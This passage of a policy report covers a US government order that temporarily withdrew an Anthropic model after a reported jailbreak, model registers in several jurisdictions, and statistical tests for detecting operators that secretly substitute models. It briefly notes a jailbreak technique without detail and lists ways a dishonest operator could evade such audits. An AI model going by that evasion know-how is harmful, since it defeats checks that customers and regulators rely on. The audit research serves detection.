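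The second letter largely avoided this problem. Anthropic only had to establish that an account belonged to an organisation on the government's list, and the organisation's foreign employees were covered too. AI companies already vet organisations in this way for cybersecurity work. The arrangement relies on each organisation to control who uses its account and is practical only for a short list.

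### What changed afterwards

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding, and blocked requests to Fable go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on at least the first criterion.

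Lutnick's third letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing. The government will therefore learn more about misuse from Anthropic's records. But none of the commitments Anthropic has published involves checking users' nationality, so a second order with the same terms would probably lead to another complete shutdown. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

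On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

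Sharing models with the government remained officially voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had invited developers to share new models up to 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. Spencer Fane concludes that the voluntary framework has become coercive in practice, which is a fair reading of Kessler's remark.

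Some members of Congress instead want to give the government explicit power over frontier models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Republican Nathaniel Moran on 23 July (Yona, 2026, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*). According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents.

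### A national off switch

The speed of the shutdown is encouraging for anyone worried about dangerous models. Anthropic withdrew Fable from hundreds of millions of people within hours, fixed the weakness that worried the government and restored the model in less than three weeks. Nobody could do that with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June while Fable was unavailable. US government evaluators judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

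But speed is valuable only if the government recalls the right model. If weaker models could do what Fable did for Amazon's researchers, attackers lost very little on 12 June, while defenders who had been using Mythos lost a powerful tool. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Foreign governments saw the same speed as a threat. On 17 June, five days after the shutdown, the leaders of the G7 countries had lunch with AI executives in Evian, France. According to Mondaq, President Emmanuel Macron warned them that if the US "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", this would damage both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he called it a "good thing" that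 Washington recognised the danger of such models, but described its response as "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

Trump did not answer the warning directly in public. He called the meeting "great" and said that talks with Anthropic were "going fine", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, avoided criticising the order and spoke of shared security interests. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set standards for testing models. The leaders agreed to discuss common standards and planned a meeting of ministers for September. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was wary of common standards because he thought American companies could entrench themselves abroad by writing and enforcing them.

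Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron also wanted European access through "trusted partners". Lutnick used the same phrase nine days later, but Anthropic restored Mythos to American organisations first. Allies still depended on an American official to decide who was on the list.

Ordinary customers had even less influence than governments. They had no notice of the order and no part in the negotiations. Spencer Fane now advises companies to provide for sudden withdrawals in their contracts and to have a substitute model ready. A substitute from another American developer would be subject to the same government. Mondaq reports that the US and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so a customer who wants a leading model outside US control will usually have to use a Chinese one.

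## Can a register show who controls and runs each model?

The Commerce Department knew where to send its letter in June because Anthropic had trained Fable and sold it under its own name. Officials would have more trouble identifying who was responsible for a model that a little-known company had adapted and was running on rented machines abroad. They could look up the responsible company in a model register, a central database, usually run by a government, in which companies record their models and who is responsible for them. Governments already keep such databases for drugs, chemicals and nuclear material.

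### The 2024 proposal

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that national governments register the most capable AI models. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if the model met any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the training data came to at least 10^14 tokens;
- the model uses at least 10^12 of its weights at a time;
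- training took at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has proved able to help people enter one.

The numbers are examples, chosen to leave out every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. The last condition has a much lower threshold because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large.

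Unlike a licence, registration would not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The developer would mostly report things it already knew: the model's size, the computing power and kinds of data used in training, an outline of the design, the results of its own safety tests, and how it protects the weights.

To limit the paperwork, developers could group similar models into a "family". A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by about 20% in size, training compute, data or a dangerous capability, or if it came out some years after the first. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. But if each version used 15% more compute than the last, the fifth new version would use about twice as much as the original (1.15^5 ≈ 2) without triggering a full entry. Developers would also have to check their entries twice a year, which should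 correct the compute figure, though possibly months after the release.

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers for enforcement. A business could use a model above the thresholds only if the developer had registered it, which the business could check on a public website. Only approved officials could see the rest of the register. The rules would be backed by fines set as a percentage of turnover. But a business that finds no entry for a model still has to work out whether the model needed one, and that depends on figures developers tend to keep secret. The proposal expects developers to give large customers assurances in their contracts.

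### What the proposal would record about control

The entry would identify the developer or owner by legal name, registration number and address. Shareholders, parent companies and the percentage of foreign ownership are listed only as optional. A shell company like the one Anthropic says MiniMax used could therefore complete the required fields truthfully without disclosing who owns it.

The register would show whether the public can download a model's weights, but not which companies hold private copies. Developers would name any cloud provider that hosts the model, so Claude's entry would list both Amazon and Microsoft. It would not show that Amazon runs its own copy on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's Foundry.

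The register deliberately leaves out data-centre locations, because listing them could help spies or saboteurs. It also leaves out licensed operators, apart from an optional field for major clients, so Moonshot could register Kimi without mentioning that Cursor had built a product on it.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, went further on one point by requiring developers of the largest models with potential military uses to report who owned the weights.

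### The registers in force

China lists services, the EU lists models, and New York will list companies when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | China | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million a year |
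| What the filing covers | The service and its provider | The model and its provider | The developer, its offices and its main owners |
| When | Before launch, with changes due within ten working days | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially |
| Penalty | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day, after a hearing |

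China's register is the largest. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reported 346 services at the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a total of 796 services and 481 applications by 28 February 2026. The regulator added 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, which brings the totals to 868 and 530.

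The two totals reflect different procedures. A company that offers its own model to the public goes through a national filing. If an application only calls a model that someone else has already filed, through an API or by other means, its provider registers with a local office, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) explains. The company with its own model also makes a second filing. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe this "dual filing", in which the provider files its algorithm with the central regulator and the generative service with the provincial one.

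Products already on the market must prominently display the model's name and their filing or registration number. This lets ordinary users trace an app to an official record, which neither the EU nor New York makes possible. But the label is only a declaration, and if Kimi requests were forwarded to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, it would not have revealed this.

The EU AI Act applies to the company that puts a model on the European market, wherever that company is based, and a provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU. If the provider of a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations fails to notify the European Commission, the Commission can put the model on its list anyway. The Commission must publish that list while protecting trade secrets.

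Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. These powers are more useful for tracing control than the notification, which is about whether the model meets the threshold. The Commission could ask a provider to say who hosts its model, but only if it needs the answer to check compliance with the Act. A separate EU register covers high-risk uses of AI, such as in policing or education. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory.

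New York requires the most disclosure about ownership. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the official text of the section on registration, requires a privately held developer to name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A developer owned by five partners with 20% each would have to name all of them, although none would meet the 25% ownership test in the American banking rules. The rule is much weaker if the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange. The developer then has to name only owners of 50% or more, so a subsidiary of a big technology company would usually name only its parent.

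Only companies that train models must file, so a cloud company that hosts someone else's model doesn't have to. The filing must identify the developer, but it doesn't have to list the developer's models, the machines they run on or the companies licensed to run them. Developers must publish a separate report when they release a new model. The state will publish the names of developers that have filed and withhold their contact details, but it is unclear from the section whether the public will see who owns them.

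New York could fill some of these gaps without a new law. The section lets the supervising office, DIGIT, decide what else the form must contain, and the office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. DIGIT could add a question about hosting to the form.

### A fine-tuned model on rented servers

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. A Canadian company with $20 million in revenue downloads them and uses another 10^23 operations to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further for a particular task. The company then rents servers in Japan and sells a chatbot to customers in Europe and New York.

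The Commission's list should include the original model, under the Chinese developer's name, but it would probably not include the Canadian version. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model counts as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Here that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than a hundred times what the Canadians used.

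New York would not list either company for this model, because it is below the state's threshold of 10^26 operations. China would list the Canadian company only if it offered the chatbot to the public in mainland China. The company would then probably need a full filing in its own name, because it had altered the model instead of calling one already on file. Neither version used enough training compute to be covered by the 2024 proposal, so each would be covered only if it met one of the other conditions.

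If the Chinese developer had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the original model, it would have to register in New York, provided that its revenue was high enough and the model was deployed or operating there. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that later fine-tuning counts towards the total. But even if the original model's operations counted towards the Canadians' total, their revenue would exempt them from registering.

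The 2024 proposal would now cover the original model. It places a developer's own fine-tuned versions in the same family but has no separate rule for outsiders who fine-tune published weights. If the Canadian company counted as the developer, its entry would list the Japanese cloud provider but not the servers' location. If it didn't count, officials would find only the Chinese company, which can't switch the chatbot off and may not know it exists. The Japanese provider could switch it off, and its customer records would be the best way to find the Canadian company.

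### Are the entries true and current?

All of these registers depend on what companies enter. McKernon and colleagues would require reported training compute to be within 10% of an independent assessment, but they don't propose routine assessments. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent for large penalties, since the US fined it $4.3 billion for software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen deceived a regulator that had test results, while an official reading a list of shareholders has no other evidence to check it against.

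New York's AI oversight office has had little time to hire staff to check what companies report about their owners. *Newsday* reported the office's first full-time hire on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the registration portal opened seven weeks later, on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' safety frameworks, but that is different from tracing shareholders. Because FinCEN exempts American companies from reporting their owners, the office also lacks a full federal list to compare with companies' reports.

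The penalty for a missing or false disclosure is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for specified failures, such as certain misleading statements. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

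The best reply is that even a false entry helps an investigator. It commits a named company to a statement that officials can check against a compute provider's files or technical evidence of what the machines ran, and the company can be punished for lying. This works only against companies that file.

Entries also go out of date. Fable was back within three weeks of its withdrawal, so a register updated every six months could have missed the whole episode. In 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports from developers, but McKernon and colleagues thought this would be a constant burden on companies and reveal little more. A duty to report particular events makes more sense than a shorter interval, since ownership may stay the same for years and then change in a day. New York's form includes an event trigger for model transfers. Moving a model to servers in another country wouldn't set it off, because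 the law doesn't require developers to report hosting.

### Security and small firms

A central list of the most capable models, their weaknesses and their defences would attract spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. They propose keeping the register confidential and leaving out the most dangerous details, including locations. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Each state would then not have to build its own system, but more officials would have access to the reports.

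Some fields in a register are much more dangerous to publish than others. The results of a failed safety test could be very useful to an attacker, but a list of shareholders would be little help to someone trying to steal weights. A government could therefore publish the names of owners and operators and keep the rest confidential. The 2024 proposal keeps nearly everything secret, so a customer or journalist trying to find out who controlled a model would learn only that it was registered.

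The burden on small companies depends mostly on thresholds. New York exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from registering and divides the office's running costs among the large ones. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) extends to any company under common control, so a big company can't escape by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the same exemptions keep the Canadian company in the example off the register. Officials are least likely to have heard of small operators, so exempting them removes much of the register's value for tracing control.

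China's local registration for API-based applications suggests a compromise in which small operators file a much shorter form than developers do. The form would list the operator's name, its owner, the original model and the hosting company. An honest firm could complete it in perhaps an hour, but someone would still have to find the firms that didn't file.

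## How can an outsider tell which model a service is really running?

A register entry describes only the model that a company says it offers. The Canadian company in the last example could file an accurate form for its fine-tuned model and then answer half of its customers' questions with a smaller one, and most customers wouldn't notice. Researchers call it model substitution when a company serves a different or degraded model from the one it advertises and bills for. Several groups have developed tests for this, most of which need only an ordinary customer account and something to compare the answers with.

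### Why operators substitute models

An operator that serves a different model from the one it advertises usually does so to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights, but serves the 70-billion version. A less drastic way to save money is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the memory needed for the larger model's weights from about 810 gigabytes to 405, so the operator needs fewer chips.

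Some substitutions have innocent causes. An operator may send requests to a less busy version of a model when demand is high, or misconfigure its servers.

Undisclosed substitution can also distort safety tests. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared developers' official services with three unofficial resellers. They sent disguised harmful requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored how harmful the answers were. The average harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google's own service and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. A safety researcher using one of these resellers would have reported that the model was safer than it is.

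Legal approvals have the same weakness. The European Commission's findings about a model apply only to the version that its evaluators tested. If the operator later compresses or replaces that model, customers get one that no official has examined. Officials also need to identify the model behind a service when they check that an operator has withdrawn a banned model and isn't serving it under another name.

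### What the auditor can see

An auditor with a customer account can send prompts and read answers. One answer is weak evidence of which model is running, because a model chooses each token at random from a list of likely ones and can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Even with randomness turned off, an outsider can't reliably identify a model by checking whether its outputs exactly match those of a known copy. Cai and colleagues set several services to choose the most likely token every time, sent them 100 prompts, and compared the results with copies of the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in how chips and software do arithmetic can change one token, which then changes everything after it.

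Honest operators also choose different settings. They may use a different temperature, discourage the model from repeating itself, or add hidden instructions to every prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *API-TAIL* that even the developer of one model they audited discourages repetition on its own service. An auditor who accepts only one configuration as genuine will falsely accuse honest companies.

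The auditor therefore has to look for patterns across many answers and accept some errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of honest services that end in an accusation. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of audits that end in an accusation when the service has substituted another model. Both rates are needed to judge a test, since a test that never led to an accusation would have no false alarms but would also detect nothing. False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing, so an auditor who tested an honest service every day with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly accuse it about 18 times a year.

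The available methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the service must return | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Answers | Nothing |
| Benchmark scores | Answers | Known scores for the claimed model |
| Text classifier | Answers | Many sample answers from each candidate model |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers, usually several per prompt | Sample answers from a trusted copy |
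| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | The claimed model's weights |
| API-TAIL | One answer per prompt | The claimed model's weights |
| Reasoning-summary check | A specially marked summary | The operator's cooperation during setup |

### Names, scores and writing style

Many models will name their developer if a user asks. Cai and colleagues put such questions to four open-weight models and their compressed versions, 500 times each. The answers gave at most a family name, such as "Gemma", and a developer. Answers about size or compression level were correct less than 5% of the time. An operator can also instruct a model to claim another identity. A hidden instruction to claim to be Meta's Llama greatly reduced the accuracy of this check on all three non-Llama models they tested, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

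Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, are better at exposing a much weaker substitute than a compressed version of the same model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and the 8B version scored 62.8%, so an auditor could easily tell them apart. But a version of the 70B model compressed to 8 bits scored 77.8%, and it did better than the original on a test of graduate-level science. An operator can also blame a slightly low score on its temperature setting if it doesn't disclose the setting.

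The choice of benchmark also affects how easily a substitution can be detected. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that one reseller seemed to be serving in its place. Their scores differed by less than two percentage points on graduate-level science, but on competition mathematics GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen 3.3%.

Text classifiers look for differences in style. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models to tell the original versions from compressed ones. Accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing. Earlier researchers using the same method had reached about 98% on unrelated models and about 80% on larger and smaller models in the same series.

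LLMmap, a related tool, sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the nearest match to its answers in a database of known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested it on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three that substituted another model. It detected 95% of substitutions with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the substitutes were all different models rather than compressed versions of the advertised one, so the result doesn't show that LLMmap can detect compression.

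### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. The tester collects answers from both, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source. This doesn't require guessing what the substitute is.

To compare two answers to a prompt, they line them up and count the positions at which both have the same token. They do this for pairs of answers from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. Leaving aside some rescaling, the statistic is:

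average matches within the trusted sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches in mixed pairs

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 10 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If both run the same model, mixed pairs, with one answer from each, should also match at about 10 positions, and the statistic is about 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 8 positions, the statistic is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4.

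Even two sets of answers from the same model will differ somewhat by chance. To measure how much, the auditor repeatedly compares the trusted copy with itself, or repeatedly pools the service's answers with the trusted copy's and splits them at random. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate flags the service if its difference from the trusted copy is larger than 95% of these chance differences.

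Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models that they had either compressed or watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern in the text. They requested an average of 10 continuations for each of 25 Wikipedia snippets. The median detection rate was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones, but this matters little because serving these models at 16 bits is commonly accepted.

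The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had made a single pass through 1,000 examples. A regulator could use this to find out whether an operator had altered a registered model. Across 13 models, the test always distinguished every pair except some within the Llama family. It detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-3.1 only 75% of the time, but a benchmark should expose that swap easily, so an auditor would do well to use both the test and a benchmark.

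Cai and colleagues had less success with the method. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, and its detection rate was usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but only when the compressed version wrote most of the answers. When that version wrote only a fifth of them, the detection rate fell to about 5%.

### Substituting only some of the answers

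An operator that replaces a share ρ of its answers saves less money but is much harder to catch. The service's answers are then a mixture:

service = (1 − ρ) × claimed model + ρ × substitute

If a service replaces a fraction ρ of the claimed model's answers with a substitute's, it differs from the claimed model by ρ times as much as the substitute does. Suppose the claimed model's answers average 200 words and the substitute's average 180. With half the answers replaced, the service averages 190 words. With 5% replaced, it averages 199, so the difference the auditor has to detect falls from ten words to one.

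The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. If the length of individual answers has a standard deviation of 40 words, and the auditor wants the difference to be three times the random error, the number of answers needed is:

(3 × 40 ÷ 20ρ)² = (6 ÷ ρ)²

This gives 144 answers when the substituted share ρ is 50% and 14,400 when it is 5%, because the required sample grows as 1/ρ². The same rule applies to Model Equality Testing because its statistic is a squared distance, so its expected value at 5% substitution is a hundredth of its value at 50%.

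Larger audits are affordable. The most expensive of Gao and colleagues' Wikipedia audits cost $0.14, so one a hundred times as large would cost $14. The main obstacle is that a larger sample also makes differences caused by an honest operator's settings easier to detect. If those settings shorten the average answer by one word, and replacing 5% of answers would do the same, a test of average length cannot distinguish the honest operator from one that makes the replacements.

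Auditors can do better by looking for individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever give. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests services by requesting random numbers and strings. Models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. Suppose the substitute gives a revealing answer half the time and the claimed model never does. If the service uses the substitute for 50% of requests, an auditor needs 11 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. At 5%, the auditor needs 119 requests, which is about eleven times as many rather than a hundred times as many.

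In practice, the claimed model sometimes gives odd answers too, and once these outnumber the substitute's, the number of queries needed moves back towards 1/ρ². When 30% of the answers came from a substitute, Zhang, Zhang and Qin detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but they counted only pairs of models that their preparatory tests had shown to be distinguishable. When they had samples from the substitute, they could estimate its share of the answers to within four percentage points.

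### Token probabilities and API-TAIL

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how likely the model was to choose each token. If the service returns its probabilities, the auditor can compare the two. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that relies on software alone, though they give no detection or false-alarm rates for it. They found that the same models' probabilities varied slightly with the software and chips used to run them. Many services don't return probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

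API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues developed at the company TokenRhythm and published in October 2026, needs only the text. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the claimed model over each answer and calculates how surprising that model finds it. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of one in two scores 0.7 and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Adding up the tokens gives a score for the whole answer:

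z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer with a z of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than the claimed model's typical answer. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model adds a few answers with unusually high scores. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the common shift, and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

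Mei and colleagues simulated honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations and set the limit high enough for all of them to pass. In a test with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, the limit was 7 in 200, so they would flag a service with 8.

They checked false alarms on 26 endpoints, each being one model at one company, that appeared honest from their documentation and a short test. None set off the alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. To measure detection, they mixed answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. The table shows some of the detection rates for audits of 200 requests:

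| Claimed model and substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (long answers) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the older Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host (long answers) | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same substitute from an outside host (short answers) | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same substitute from the developer's platform (long answers) | 0% | 0% | 7% |
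| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper sibling (short answers) | 29% | 89% | 100% |

Unrelated models are easy to catch even when they answer only a small share of requests. The older Qwen model is harder to catch, and the auditor almost never does so when the model runs on the developer's own platform and writes long answers. The substitute is nominally the same model in both long-answer rows, so how a company hosts a model can matter as much as which model it is.

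Mei and colleagues also adapted Model Equality Testing to allow for the same range of honest settings. The adapted test detected none of the services that replaced 10% of their answers. This result is consistent with what Cai and colleagues found for partial substitution. However, Mei and colleagues were comparing their own method with their own version of a rival, so an independent test would be useful.

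API-TAIL counts serving a model with 8-bit weights as honest, so it is not meant to catch an operator that only compresses a model that much. Model Equality Testing would suit a customer who objects to such compression better. API-TAIL can also wrongly flag a company. It flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although the operator openly says that it adds its own instructions to prompts.

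An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out closed models.

### Marking the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes hiding a secret mark in that summary. The method requires the operator to cooperate at the start.

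The auditor gives each model a secret list of about 30% of its vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model slightly prefer those words when it writes summaries. The operator uses the add-on but cannot see the list. Later, the auditor counts the listed words in a summary. If a different model from the one the service claims to run wrote the summary, the count usually doesn't match the claimed model. The word preference is not applied to the model's answers, and their quality hardly changed in tests.

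Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested seven combinations of claimed and actual model, substituting half of the summaries. On average, they detected 97.5% to 100% of the substituted summaries, depending on the subject, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the worst combination, they detected 87.4%. Without the mark, the best of three text classifiers in each subject averaged 54% to 87% at the same false-alarm rate. However, the models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and the auditor had prepared for each of them.

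The check covers only the summary, so an operator could have the genuine model write a short summary and a cheaper one write the long answer. Rewriting also weakens the mark, with average detection falling to 79% after translation-based rewriting. In the worst case, another model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time.

### Audits of commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints serving four Llama models at nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine but still flagged 11 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely separate model, did.

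Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original model's, but that could simply mean that it ran the same model at a lower temperature than the auditors had requested. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the answers. One of them, Together, disclosed quantisation and passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, a connection that he and his co-authors declare.

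Small differences between hosts are probably the norm. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 15 pairs of companies offering the same model and found a detectable difference in 14, which they attributed to quantisation and low-level software. The 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues tested, all sold through OpenRouter, look much better because the test, API-TAIL, tolerates such differences. Their results are mild evidence that crude substitution is uncommon on OpenRouter, but they cover only two models, and a host that replaced a few answers with those of a closely related model could have passed.

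Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5, often in places where the developers don't offer it. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and 187 research papers had relied on these services. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers and compared them with the developers' official services. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised.

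Some of those 11 failures are weaker evidence of cheating than others. In four of them, the nearest match was a larger or newer relative of the model the reseller claimed to sell, which would be a strange substitution to make deliberately. LLMmap matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but those versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small would be very unlikely to come so close, so either the resellers sent some questions to a stronger model or LLMmap, which reports the nearest entry in its database, misidentified the model.

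The reseller that seemed to serve Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini is a stronger case, because its mathematics scores also fell sharply. It charged 9% more than OpenAI. Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much worse the answers were.

The largest loss of quality came from endpoints that passed the identity check. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect the resellers were using the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

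In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore tested more than the model's identity. They audited ten commercial gateways, services that sell many companies' models through one interface. In a 25-turn conversation, they told the model a name and a preference, changed the preference halfway through, and asked for both at the end. A wrong answer can mean that the gateway has dropped earlier parts of the conversation or switched models. They also counted tokens themselves and compared the totals with the bill. They found undisclosed model substitutions, lost context and charges that differed from the advertised prices.

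Developers are well placed to check outside hosts because they have the original weights and know the intended settings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers also offer customers a simple service for checking a reseller's model.

### Closed models and the limits of a result

For a closed model, an outsider has no trusted copy to run. An auditor investigating a reseller can use answers from the developer's official service as a reference, but this doesn't work for investigating the developer itself. If OpenAI quietly compressed GPT-5 on its own servers, the reference answers would change too. An auditor who had saved earlier answers could show that something had changed, but not whether OpenAI had replaced the model, compressed it or adjusted a setting.

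Black-box tests also can't locate a model or identify who controls it. The same weights with the same settings give the same range of answers in Virginia and in Malaysia. If the Canadian company's chatbot resembled the Chinese original, that would help an investigator trace where the weights came from, but it wouldn't show who was running them or whose chips they were on.

A positive result justifies asking the operator questions, but it is weak proof of fraud because it doesn't show why the answers differ. A negative result applies only to the sampled requests. Operators can change models at any time, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to repeat a few checks every day or every few thousand requests.

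A dishonest operator can make detection harder by recognising well-known test questions and sending them to the genuine model, replacing fewer answers when it suspects an audit, withholding token probabilities, or training a substitute to imitate the original. Auditors can respond by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Gao and colleagues designed their test to work on whatever task the customer has, and API-TAIL uses real conversations. But Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to outsiders is reliable against a determined operator. They look instead to hardware attestation, which the operator has to agree to provide.

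## How can an operator's account of what its machines ran be checked?

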